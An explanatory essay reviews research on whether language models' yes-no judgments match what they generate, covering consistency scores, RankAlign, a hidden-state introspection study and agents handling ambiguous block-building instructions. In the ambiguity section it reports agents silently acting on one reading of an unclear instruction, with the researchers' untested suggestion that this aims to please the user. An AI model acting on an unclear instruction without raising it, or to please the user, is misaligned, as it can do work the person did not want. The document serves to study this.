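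Counting how often the validator approves would be a poor measure. Qwen3-0.6B, which answered YES to every logic problem, would probably get a perfect score. So the researchers ask the generator for a correct answer in some cases and a wrong one in others. Let r be 1 if they asked for a correct answer and −1 if they asked for a wrong one, and let v be 1 if the validator answers True and −1 if it answers False. Then

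consistency = share of cases in which v = r

A model asked for a correct and a wrong answer to 89541 − 9374 might give 80167 and 98815. It is consistent on both if, as validator, it then labels 80167 True and 98815 False. In some tasks, the validator instead chooses between two texts shown in random order. A model that always gives the same reply as validator scores about 50% for consistency in either version.

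| Model | Trivia | Changing a text's style | Arithmetic | Arithmetic with planning | Conflicting instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 89.6% | 92.6% | 67.7% | 66.0% | 79.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 94.3% | 75.6% | 62.0% | 52.0% | 75.8% |
| Alpaca-30B | 79.9% | 74.6% | 53.9% | 50.2% | 49.0% | 59.9% |

Alpaca's average includes a sixth task, on harmful questions. These figures are for models from 2023 and are weak evidence about current ones. Consistency probably still depends heavily on the task, so a good result on trivia does not justify trusting a model's judgments of its arithmetic.

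An inconsistent pair does not show whether the generator or the validator was wrong. If the generator is asked for a wrong answer but writes a correct one, the validator is right to answer True, yet the pair counts as inconsistent. A model can also be consistent but mistaken. The generator's output is not fully unprompted, since its prompt specifies whether the answer should be correct or wrong, which people rarely do in ordinary use.

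Fine-tuning can also narrow the gap. Training Alpaca-30B on its own consistent pairs, without labels, raised its consistency from 60% to about 93%. Its written answers and its judgments both improved.

### From one answer to a ranking of all candidates

Checking only the answers that a model writes leaves out all those it might have written. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, compare two scores for every candidate answer. The validator's score is the log odds of Yes against No, adding up different spellings of each word. The generator's score is the log odds of writing the candidate:

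generator score = log [p(A) / (1 − p(A))]

where A is the candidate's first token. The measure is the correlation between the two scores over all questions and candidates.

Gemma-2-2B's answers to yes-or-no questions sometimes differed from what it was likely to write without being asked. It answered Yes when asked whether poodles are mammals, but "mammal" ranked only 554th among the study's examples by how likely the model was to write it. It answered No when asked whether olives are fruit, although "fruit" was its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of".

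On questions of this type, the model's yes-no answers ranked correct categories above incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.97. The correlation between the validator's and generator's scores was 0.76, but much of that came from the difference between correct and incorrect categories. Among correct categories alone it was 0.55, so the validator's score accounted for about 30% of the variation in the generator's. When the task was to find a synonym that fits a sentence, the AUROC was 0.86 and the correlation among correct answers was 0.33. For trivia, that correlation was 0.19.

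So a margin can be an excellent classifier and still predict poorly which of several correct answers the model will write. Rodriguez and colleagues regard this as inconsistency, which seems too strict. A person would also agree that a poodle is a mammal but finish the sentence "A poodle is a" with "dog", because that is more natural. The olive case comes closer to a contradiction. But whether the gap is a fault makes no difference for predicting what a model will write.

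The RankAlign training method takes two question-answer pairs and trains the model to give Yes a higher probability for the one whose answer it is more likely to write. This brought the probability of Yes more in line with the probability of writing the answer, but sometimes reduced accuracy. For categories, the correlation between the two among correct answers rose from 0.55 to 0.88, while the AUROC of the yes-no answers fell from 0.97 to 0.935. For synonyms, AUROC rose slightly, but the model became much worse at producing correct synonyms. On trivia, the trained model accepted 40% of correct answers, down from 64%. These results come from models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, but they suggest that making yes-no answers reflect what a model would write is a different goal from making them correct.

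### What a model can report about its own hidden states

In all these cases, the model answers questions about a text. Researchers have also asked models about their own computation. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) changed a model's hidden states and asked it where the change was, to test whether such answers directly describe what happened inside the model.

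The prompt lists nine short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly." While the model processes them, a script adds the same vector to the hidden state of every token in one sentence, leaving the words unchanged. The prompt ends with a question about which sentence was altered, and the model's answer is the digit from 1 to 9 with the highest logit. A linear probe at the last prompt token, trained on 288 labelled trials at a time, also predicts the altered sentence. Hahami and colleagues had found that such changes can push a model towards Yes whether or not it has detected anything, so the study does not simply ask whether anything was altered.

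The table shows accuracy for OLMo 3 32B, a base model whose developers released versions from throughout its training. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The added vector was four times as long as a typical hidden state.

| Stage of training | Layer of the change | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
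| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, the location was easy to decode but the model could not report it. This looks like an extreme case of the demand gap, since a model that has had so little training can hardly be expected to follow the question. The released model reported changes at layer 0 well and changes at layer 6 poorly, so one bad result does not show a general inability to report. (Rubin and colleagues chose the layer-0 setting after seeing that it gave the best answers. They also did not correct for any preference the model may have for particular digits.)

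Even before the network was trained, a probe could decode the location with 37.2% accuracy, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. In separate networks with random weights, a probe could still find traces of a stronger change 256 tokens after the list, although the prompt contained no question. The architecture alone carries these traces forward, since an untrained network has not learned to judge which sentence changed.

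Rubin and colleagues caution that a correct answer need not mean that the model can inspect its computation in general, because the information was accessible enough for a linear probe to find. A correct answer also gives little reason to trust the model's explanation of why it wrote something else. The study did not test whether the added vector changed what the model wrote when nobody asked about the vector, or whether the model's answers relied on the same features as the probe.

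### Acting on one reading of an ambiguous instruction

Giving an agent an unclear instruction shows whether it objects unprompted or simply acts. In *LLMエージェントにおける指示曖昧性の内部表現解析*, a Japanese conference paper without peer review, Kaide and Inoue (2026) studied this in a game where a model builds structures from coloured blocks. If told to put a green block on top, but not on top of what, the agent may pick a position and place the block there.

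One study compared two ways of detecting ambiguous instructions. The first used the agent's reply, which counted as an objection if it contained a phrase such as "unclear" or lacked a valid command. The second used a linear probe on the hidden states. Some prompts included a hint telling the agent to write "AMBIGUOUS" if an instruction was too unclear to carry out. The table gives macro F1 for Qwen3-14B.

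| Prompt | Reply, no hint | Probe, no hint | Reply, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.486 | 0.651 | 0.627 |
| With worked examples | 0.500 | 0.648 | 0.596 |
| With written reasoning | 0.496 | 0.608 | 0.583 |
| With both | 0.510 | 0.659 | 0.624 |

Only 72 of the 697 test instructions were ambiguous, so an agent that never objected would score about 0.47. The replies given without the hint therefore hardly distinguished ambiguous instructions from clear ones. When the prompt included the hint, the replies did almost as well as the probe. When it also included examples and reasoning, they scored 0.624, compared with 0.625 for a probe trained under that prompt. The agent could recognise some ambiguous instructions when told to look for them, but this ability had little effect on its behaviour when it was not told to.

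Zavattari and colleagues found the reverse. In their study, agents asked questions about requests that a probe of their hidden states classified as clear. In both cases, the information a probe could decode about the request predicted the agent's behaviour poorly.

Kaide and Inoue suggest that the agent may prefer to act because it tries to please the user, but they did not test this. A simpler explanation is that, without the hint, the agent is prompted for building commands with no mention of objecting. Adding the hint to the plain prompt reduced success on clear instructions from 23.7% to 9.8%, possibly because the agent objected to some of those too.

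The evidence for the probe is modest. Its scores come from the best layer and token position in each setting, which favours the probe, and earlier systems fine-tuned for this task had reached 0.73 and 0.82. Kaide and Inoue acknowledge that the probe may rely on shortcuts in the text and that they have shown only a correlation. But the difference between replies with and without the hint does not depend on the probe, and is more direct evidence that asking changes what the agent does.

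### Testing a readout against behaviour

A model's yes-or-no answers can be a valid way to classify text but a poor measure of what guides the model's own generation. Checking the answers against expert labels cannot show whether this is the case, because those labels describe only the text. A better test would also record what the model does in an ordinary task.

Suppose a model summarises 50 violent and 50 peaceful passages, and adds a content warning to 30 of the violent ones and 2 of the peaceful ones. A readout that identifies violence perfectly would predict the warnings correctly in 78 of 100 cases, but the experts' labels would do as well without any access to the model. To show that the readout measures something that guides the summaries, researchers would have to find that it predicts which of the 50 violent passages get a warning. RankAlign's correlation among correct answers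 is a test of this kind, and it was much lower than the accuracy of the answers would suggest.

The question and the task should be in separate conversations. If a model is asked whether a passage is violent and then asked to summarise it, the question and answer remain in its context and may change the summary, as the hint changed the agent's replies. An unprompted probe on the model's internal states while it summarises avoids this problem but usually needs more labels.

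Even a readout that predicts the warnings may only be correlated with their cause. Researchers can test this by applying the interventions described earlier while the model writes the summary instead of while it answers a question. If the probe's direction contributes to the warnings, changing the value along it should add or remove them, while a change of the same size along an unrelated direction should not. If the change alters the model's Yes or No but not its summaries, the direction affects the answer but has no detectable role in the summaries.
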